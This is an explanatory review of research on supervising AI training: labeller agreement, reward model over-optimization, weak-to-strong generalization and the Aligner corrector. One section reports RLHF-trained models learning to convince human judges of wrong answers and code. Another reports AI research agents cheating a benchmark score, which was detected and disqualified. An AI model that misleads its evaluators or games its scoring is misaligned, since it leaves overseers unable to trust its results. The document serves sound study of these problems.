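Human feedback seems to have made model size more useful. GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters gave true and informative answers to 19.3%, 18.6% and 25.1% of TruthfulQA questions, so size made little difference before the feedback. InstructGPT models of the same sizes did so for 28.5%, 46.4% and 68.9%. This fits the idea that human labels mainly bring out what a model already knows.

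The relevance of the labels mattered more than their number. OpenAI also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. They also slightly preferred the model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations to the FLAN and T0 models. Classification and question answering dominate such collections because they are easy to mark, but they made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

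### How far labellers agree

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of it, agreed on 77.3%. Carelessness is probably not the main reason they disagreed, since OpenAI's own researchers had agreed only 73% of the time in an earlier project on summaries.

If every comparison had a correct answer and labellers erred independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each was right about 84% of the time (0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726). But shared mistakes also produce agreement, so the real accuracy could be lower. For a story or a list of ideas there may be no correct answer, in which case the disagreement is a difference in taste. Independent mistakes, shared mistakes and differences in taste could all be present at the same agreement rate.

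Because of cost, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, so there was usually no majority vote. The reward model had to average out the random errors, and did so fairly well. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. These rates are close to how often labellers agreed with each other.

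InstructGPT still made systematic errors. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there is no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly responsible, because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. The instructions also put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training, while the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Some of the mismatch between the labels and what OpenAI wanted therefore came from OpenAI's own instructions, and more labellers following them would have reproduced it.

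### Over-optimization

A reward model that predicts labellers' judgements well on ordinary answers can still fail once another model is trained to maximise its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human labellers would have required a huge number of judgements, so they replaced them with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and defined its score as the true quality of an answer.

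The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score R:

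- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times that at the peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

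Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the proxy's failure on answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Optimization favors the answers where this systematic error is largest. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy score would be real on average, so optimization would be less effective than it looks but never harmful.

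Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A penalty on KL divergence, like the β term in InstructGPT, kept the model from drifting as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

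Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the new model's answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions they did not test, that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount, but every round would require new comparisons from the labellers.

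Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but over-optimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

The gold model cannot be wrong in these experiments, because its score defines quality. Real labellers can prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this error.

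### Training a model to convince its judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for that error with human judges on two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that task, 34 on average.

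The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models: one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their judges, who usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

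The judges of the reading task were 35 experienced readers with three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code. All of them could earn more by judging correctly. In the table, the false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
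|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They were trying at least as hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

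The trained models' wrong answers had fewer visible faults. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the judge's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on their tests.

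These results may reflect this particular experiment more than RLHF in general. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the findings. They report that the reward model in the QuALITY experiment never saw the story. Without the story, a reward model cannot check an answer against the text, so it can reward little except how convincing the argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, although they did not repeat the tests with human judges.

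People with limited time accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and the criticism does not undermine that finding. It raises doubt about how often a competently built RLHF system would produce such a model. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled the judges far less, which also suggests that the quality of the reward is decisive. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has happened in production systems.

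### Why better models are harder to label

Labels are most useful when they mark the mistakes a model still makes, but those mistakes become harder to notice as the model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and labellers notice 30 of the mistakes. A later model gets 10 wrong, but labellers notice only 2. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%, and approval from 70% to 98%. The share of mistakes the labels penalize has fallen from three quarters to a fifth, so further training on these labels does little to remove the rest.

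The share of mistakes that labellers notice is likely to fall, because training first removes the obvious mistakes, which are the ones that labels penalize, and because people give better models harder work. When a labeller sees no mistake in either of two answers, the choice depends on something else, such as length, tone or apparent thoroughness. For example, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and preference labelling usually leaves out this expensive step.

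The argument that size makes the problem worse is stronger than the direct evidence for it. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. But they tested only two sizes, and no mistake could be too subtle for their gold model to detect. Wen and colleagues used models of a single size.

### The reliability and supply of human comparisons

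Expert labellers should notice more, but their time is still limited. The judges in the programming experiment knew Python well and could run the code, yet they misjudged 31% of programs before any reinforcement learning. By contrast, the correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Several careful readers per question may therefore be more useful than one hurried expert, although they cost more.

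Labellers can also be unreliable about their own preferences. Wu (2026) reports that people often fail to notice when an experimenter has swapped their choice, and accept a preference they never expressed. AI judges made the same mistake. According to Wu, the usual accuracy measures for reward models can stay high even when such swaps have corrupted the training signal, so a developer who relies on them might miss the problem.

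Outsiders can no longer easily tell how many human comparisons the leading developers collect. OpenAI published detailed figures for InstructGPT but withheld details of GPT-4's dataset and training method when it released that model in 2023. Developers can also now replace some human comparisons with other methods, including AI models that grade answers against written principles.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect diminishing returns from more comparisons of the same kind. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much a model's true reward can improve:

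gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, s is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A model that stays close to its starting point cannot gain much, however good its labels. If it moves further, the number of comparisons limits the gain, and that limit rises very slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 16% if p = 1 and by 28% if p = 0.01.

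The derivation makes a considerable simplification by assuming that the true quality of each answer is independent and normally distributed. But the same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, even when the team added random noise to the labels. Like the earlier gold model, this labeller was correct by definition, so the true gain could be smaller than the formula allows if human labellers share a systematic error.

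## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment: a strong model trained on a weak model's labels

InstructGPT's labellers could usually tell when an answer was bad. It is much harder to test what happens when a model is far more capable than its labellers, because nobody would know the correct answers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a scaled-down version of the problem. They replaced the human labeller with a small language model and the superhuman model with a much larger one, and used tasks for which they already had the answers.

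The large model usually did better than the small model that had labelled its training data, an effect the team called weak-to-strong generalization. The size of the gap varied greatly between tasks and depended heavily on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

### The design

Each experiment had three training runs:

1. The team fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on ground-truth labels. This model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
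2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model separately on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest, which was roughly at the level of GPT-2.

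The supervisor labelled each question without seeing the student's answers. The experiment is therefore close to direct scaling, and any improvement on the labels has to come from the student. In a later system called Aligner, the small model instead corrects existing answers.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures that improvement:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

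If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score. PGR does not show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling was. If the supervisor is right 78% of the time and the student 79.5%, PGR under the same ceiling is also 0.75.

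Burns and colleagues checked their results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, which they could not have done with a superhuman model. To avoid tailoring the methods to the tests, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team turned them all into yes/no questions, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50%. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In the reward modelling task, it had to predict which of two answers a labeller had preferred. The data for this task were comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

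These are the results of ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels:

| Task | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | little change |

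A student can have a positive PGR even when the weak labels made it worse. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors beat those supervisors but did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning on puzzles. The large model could already solve some puzzles because its pretraining data included games between fairly strong players.

Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and it gave the worst result. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They left open why reward modelling is so much harder than the language tasks. One possible reason is that its "ground truth" is people's preferences. A model trained directly on those can learn the labellers' tastes, which a small model's labels may convey badly. The team measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not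 train another model against it, so their results do not cover the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for matching every weak label, including the wrong ones. The auxiliary confidence loss instead rewards it partly for sticking to its own answers:

L = CE(f(x), (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on question x, f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probability equals the second argument, the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

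Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. With α = 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning, the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student towards "no". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's probability of "yes".

The team gradually raised α, the weight on the student's own answers, from zero to its final value over the first fifth of training. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once α passes 0.5, which happens after about 13% of training for the largest students, a weak label can no longer outweigh the student's own answer to the same question. The method therefore uses the weak labels to show the student what the task is, then relies mostly on the student's own answers.

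With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students, presumably because they have less knowledge of their own to rely on.

Part of the method works only for tasks with a few possible answers and has no obvious equivalent for essays or long programs. In each batch, the program sets the cutoff for rounding f(x) to 1 so that exactly half of the student's answers count as "yes", instead of fixing it at 0.5. It does this because the team had balanced the datasets that way. Adjusting the cutoff made little difference on most datasets but a significant one on a few.

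The confidence loss also strengthens the student's wrong answers. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested the loss on open models, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the supervisor was right 64.9% of the time. The student reached 65.9% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 62.2% with the confidence loss, which is a PGR of −11%.

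### Bootstrapping and other methods

In bootstrapping, a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then labels data for an even stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students.

Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This makes sense because several small steps are better than one large step only if PGR falls as the gap between the two models grows, which happened only on chess.

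For reward modelling, the team had more success with extra next-word training. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of all the answers in the comparison data, without indicating which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR reached 30–40% when the team also used ground truth to stop training at the best moment, which a developer without ground truth could not do.

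The team tried many other remedies, including random noise in the labels, stronger regularization (penalties that discourage large changes to the model) and training on rephrased questions. They found no consistent benefit from any of these, although they did not tune each method carefully.

### Why the student can beat its teacher

The results fit the idea, familiar from InstructGPT, that labels mainly bring out what a model already knows. The paper compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of the language tasks. On many of them, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning.

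In a second test, the team trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read answers from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. Probes trained on ground truth were right 72% of the time on the original models, compared with 82% for models fully fine-tuned on ground truth. When the team fine-tuned the models on weak labels before training the probes on ground truth, the probes' accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to find in the activations, and the probes were right more often than the weakly fine-tuned models themselves.

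Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining more directly, using hundreds of versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly during pretraining and correlated with how well a linear probe could read concepts from the model. In their mathematical model, a student that starts close enough to the right answer improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias.

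### When the student copies its teacher

With unlimited training data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor exactly, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even with limited data. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of a single epoch (one pass through the data). The student had seen no example twice, so it was not just memorizing individual labels and was probably learning which kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes.

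Stopping the student's training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires ground-truth labels. Without them, the team could only stop when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out questions, which gave about a third of the possible improvement on the language tasks.

The team also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. The students often agreed noticeably more than that, which means they were copying mistakes.

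For example, suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of yes/no questions, a student is right on 75%, and they agree on 70%. Then both are right on 52.5% of the questions and both are wrong on 17.5%. The supervisor makes 40 mistakes per 100 questions, and the student repeats 17.5 of them, or 44%. If the student's mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's, it would repeat only 25%.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging for direct scaling. Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller models' mistakes may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. The confidence loss further reduced the students' agreement with the supervisor, mostly on questions where the supervisor was wrong.

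### Mistakes that are easy or hard to copy

To test whether the type of mistake matters, the team built artificial supervisors. They took numerical features of science questions from a mid-sized model and trained linear classifiers on those features. The student could use all the features and the supervisor only some, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor.

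The team then made labels with the same overall accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn. In a third version, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached about the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, so training removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

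In a more extreme test on the original language tasks, the team added to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought, so that copying the supervisor took no skill. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss from around 0.8 to 0.046.

These tests make the headline figures much harder to apply to human supervisors. A PGR of 80% depends partly on how hard it is for GPT-4 to imitate a GPT-2-level model's mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how well a student would learn from a supervisor whose mistakes it can easily predict.

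### Two differences from supervising a superhuman model

Future models may be able to predict human mistakes well. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small language models. Burns and colleagues concede that imitation may therefore be a bigger problem for superhuman models than in their experiment.

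The researchers also concede that pretraining may have made the tasks too easy. People had written about similar questions online, so GPT-4 had seen human-level answers to them, at least indirectly. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a superhuman model might have to acquire that knowledge in other ways, and the knowledge might be harder to bring out with labels.

The team's image recognition experiment offers some evidence on the second problem. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly, and the best student classified 64.2%. The student's ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 42%. This shows that a student can beat its supervisor without having seen labelled examples in pretraining. But AlexNet's mistakes are still those of a weak model, so the result does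 not help with the first problem.

### Misfit: a theory of the gain

Several mathematical explanations have followed. In one of the simplest, published in 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur relate the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far its answers remain from the weak labels after training.

Suppose that two essays both deserve a score of 5, and the supervisor gives them 4 and 8. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The student cannot distinguish the two essays, so it has to give them the same score. The score that best fits the labels is 6, which gives the student a mean squared error of 1. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the labels, (4 + 4)/2 = 4, which equals the improvement in mean squared error, 5 − 1.

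The supervisor's errors here are −1 and +3. They have a shared part of +1, which the student inherits, and a remainder of −2 and +2, which it cannot represent and therefore drops. In general, for a linear student that fits the labels as closely as it can, and that could represent the true answers:

student's error = supervisor's error − misfit

A student flexible enough to fit every weak label has no misfit with those labels, so it does not improve on its supervisor. This happened in the test where the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes.

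A developer cannot conclude from the formula that disagreement with the supervisor is good. If the student cannot represent the true answers, some of the misfit comes from its own limitations. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases with the same supervisor, student and unlabelled data but different true answers. In one, the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. No amount of unlabelled data would let a developer tell the two cases apart, so the developer needs at least a few correct labels.

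Li and Cai also show that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher. In another of their examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The student's error differs because it depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

This theory is harder to apply to large language models, which can fit almost any set of labels, yet copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes as they grew. Limited data may partly explain this. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. The student beats the teacher only when the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few, the student learns too little about the task, and with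 too many, it can inherit the teacher's noise.

Zeinalpour and Najafi's proof concerns linear regression, but they point to a similar pattern in a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues. In that study, adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher. The fall in accuracy within one epoch in OpenAI's reward modelling task looks like the same effect. If so, a developer with a weak labeller can have too many labels as well as too few.

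### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Burns and colleagues tried training on fewer but better labels by keeping only the 5–20% about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very bad, at about 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70–80%.

They also tested training on easy examples with perfect labels. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on the average puzzle, but did no better on hard ones than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. Selecting labels by confidence carries a similar risk if the supervisor is confident mainly about easy questions.

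Later researchers have looked for better signs that a label is right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to read the weak model's internal activations and estimate the probability that its answer is correct. They then train the student only on the labels with the highest estimates. For multiple-choice questions, they trained the network on one labelled benchmark, MMLU, and applied it to five others without further training.

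These are the results, in per cent, for Qwen3-14B as the student and Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a twentieth of its size, as the supervisor:

| | Multiple choice | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.6 | 6.9 |
| Student before training | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| Student, randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0 | 38.1 |
| Student, labels chosen by supervisor's confidence | 85.7 | 37.5 |
| Student, labels chosen by trust function | 87.1 | 44.1 |
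| Student, ground-truth labels | 87.0 | 39.9 |

The multiple-choice results show how PGR can overstate a method's benefit. The untrained student already covers 78% of the gap between the supervisor and the model trained on ground truth, and training on randomly chosen weak labels raises that to 97%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement over the untrained student. On that measure, random labels achieve 87% of the gain from ground truth, and the trust function achieves all of it.

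The chess student did better with weak labels than with correct ones, mostly because the two students trained on different puzzles. The ground-truth student had the same number of examples, but the trust function had not selected them. When the team kept the selected puzzles and replaced the weak labels with the official solutions, accuracy was 43.6%, almost as high as with the weak labels. About 95% of the selected labels were already correct, and some of the rest were strong moves that the dataset did not list as the solution. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but this does not explain the student's gain, because equally easy puzzles chosen at random gave only 35.9%.

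The same team also combined trust functions with bootstrapping. They trained a chain of progressively larger students on chess, with each student labelling data for the next. The final model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 48.2%.

The trust function did not always close the gap. With OLMo2, another model family, the largest student reached 41.5% on chess, compared with 54.5% when trained on ground truth. The method also requires correct labels for a related task, and it became less reliable when the task's format changed. On chess, those correct labels came from the same collection of puzzles, which makes the test much easier than a real case where nobody can label the target task.

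Lang and colleagues ask a different question: whether the student already knows the answer. They train it to estimate this, using another dataset with ground-truth labels. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B, PGR was as follows, in per cent:

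| | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| Selective method | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |

The selective method did best on all three datasets, probably because it relies on the student's answers only where there is some evidence that they are right. But most of the gap remains on two of the datasets. Both methods also add a supervisor that judges labels rather than producing them, which OpenAI's original design lacked. Whether either method would work for superhuman models depends on whether a judge trained on questions people can mark remains accurate on questions they cannot.

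### Automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to delegate the search for better methods to AI models. The work was done partly through the Anthropic Fellows Program. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace for running experiments and could share findings and code with the others. To test a method, a copy could submit the results to a server that returned a PGR score.

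The student was Qwen 3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, both small open models. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat tasks. The nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents did better when each started with a different suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Requiring a fixed workflow of proposing, planning and then coding badly hurt their progress. Without that workflow, the agents tended to test an idea in a small experiment before running a large one.

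The agents' score of 0.97 doesn't establish that they solved the problem OpenAI posed, because they had help that a real weak supervisor would lack. The server used ground truth to calculate PGR, so the agents learned something about the correct answers from every score. By keeping whatever scored well over hundreds of hours, they could fit their methods to these particular models and this dataset.

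Anthropic tested for this by applying the two best methods to new tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. The mathematics result is good evidence that the best method was not merely fitted to the chat data, though the test used the same kind of small model.

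The best method did not produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. Anthropic suggests that this could be because the early trial tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way. It also acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given. Both explanations are plausible, and one trial is not enough to distinguish between them. For now, the result of 0.97 is better evidence that agents can optimize a clear score than that a weak supervisor can train a frontier model.

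Some agents raised their scores by cheating. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and used the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The mathematics trick resembles a legitimate method. The confidence loss also uses the student's own answers, and a developer who only wanted correct answers might be happy to use the most common one. The trick was cheating because the experiment was supposed to measure what a student can learn from a weak supervisor. The PGR score could not show whether the supervisor had played any part, so somebody had to check how the agent had obtained its result.

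Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems lack such a clear measure. In its August 2026 follow-up with Claude Opus 4.8, it again chose failures that a benchmark can score rather than tasks that are hard to supervise.

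## Aligner: a small model that rewrites a larger model's answers

The weak supervisors in OpenAI's experiment labelled each question without seeing an answer from the strong model. A supervisor that sees the answer should have an easier job, because much of it may already be right. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Peking University built this kind of supervisor in *Aligner*.

Aligner is a small language model that receives a question and another model's answer, then writes an improved answer for the user. It needs only the text of the other model's answer, so it can correct a model whose parameters are private, such as GPT-4. It is close to pure supervisory correction because every answer goes through it, although nobody checks its rewrites.

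### Training the corrector

Each training example has a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Training minimizes the average over the dataset of:

loss = −log μ(y_c | y_o, x)

Here μ is the probability that the corrector assigns to the corrected answer. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss with the original answer added to the prompt, and Ji and colleagues say a developer can implement it by changing one line of SFT code.

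They justify this loss with a bound. The upstream model π and the corrector μ together form a combined system π′, which could arrive at y_c from any original answer y_k. Its probability of producing y_c is therefore a sum over all of them, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of its terms:

π′(y_c|x) = Σ μ(y_c|y_k, x) π(y_k|x) ≥ μ(y_c|y_o, x) π(y_o|x)

Taking −log of both sides reverses the inequality:

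−log π′(y_c|x) ≤ −log μ(y_c|y_o, x) − log π(y_o|x)

The left side is the SFT loss of the combined system. The last term does not depend on the corrector, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on that loss.

Suppose the upstream model has only two possible answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the corrector turns them into y_c with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. The combined system produces y_c with probability 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, so its loss is 0.97. If the training example contains the first answer, the upper bound on that loss is −log 0.30 = 1.20. The bound is much looser with real answers, because the upstream model spreads its probability over a vast number of them and each gets very little. For a 100-token answer with an average probability of 0.5 per token, the last term of the bound alone is 69. The bound gives a reason to minimize the training loss, but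 almost no information about how good the combined system will be.

A corrector that changes everything would spoil answers that were already good. Ji and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up that trains the model to copy the original answer, and then train it on corrections. They tried the warm-up with 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and found that it improved the final corrector, although the best share was hard to determine.

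The trained corrector varies how much it edits an answer, rather than simply choosing between copying and rewriting. The team found a direction in its internal activations that controls the amount of editing. Adding or subtracting this direction changed that amount almost linearly, from copying the original to rewriting far more than usual.

Ji and colleagues argue that a small model is enough because editing an answer takes less capacity than producing one. The resources needed for training depend only on the corrector's size. By their estimate, training a 70-billion-parameter model with RLHF takes 22.5 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner. But the developer has to run a second model for every answer, which RLHF does not require.

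### Who wrote the corrections

The team collected 27,000 questions from public sources and generated answers using eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. After filtering and correction, they had 50,000 training examples.

GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The rest are probably answers that the team kept because they already met its principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The team prompted GPT-4 to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and without adding outside information. The human annotators first wrote a harmless version of the answer, then a final version that was also meant to be helpful.

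The corrector's labels therefore came largely from models much bigger than the corrector, which had 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters.

### What the percentages measure

Judges compared each corrected answer with the original. Ji and colleagues report the result as:

score = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties) × 100%

The 7-billion-parameter corrector, Aligner-7B, scored +26.9% on harmlessness with GPT-4 as the upstream model. The score is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, so in 1,000 comparisons it could mean 400 wins, 131 losses and 469 ties, or 600 wins, 331 losses and 69 ties. It does not mean that harmful answers fell by 26.9%, and it would be possible even if all of GPT-4's original answers had been harmless.

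GPT-4 made the first judgement in each comparison, and human annotators checked it. GPT-4 was prompted to declare as few ties as possible, so a slight difference could count as a full win. In one example, a user asks for brothels in Tokyo and GPT-4 replies, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The 13-billion-parameter Aligner replaces this with a long refusal that recommends joining a community group. A judge might well call the new version less harmful, even though the original reply was harmless.

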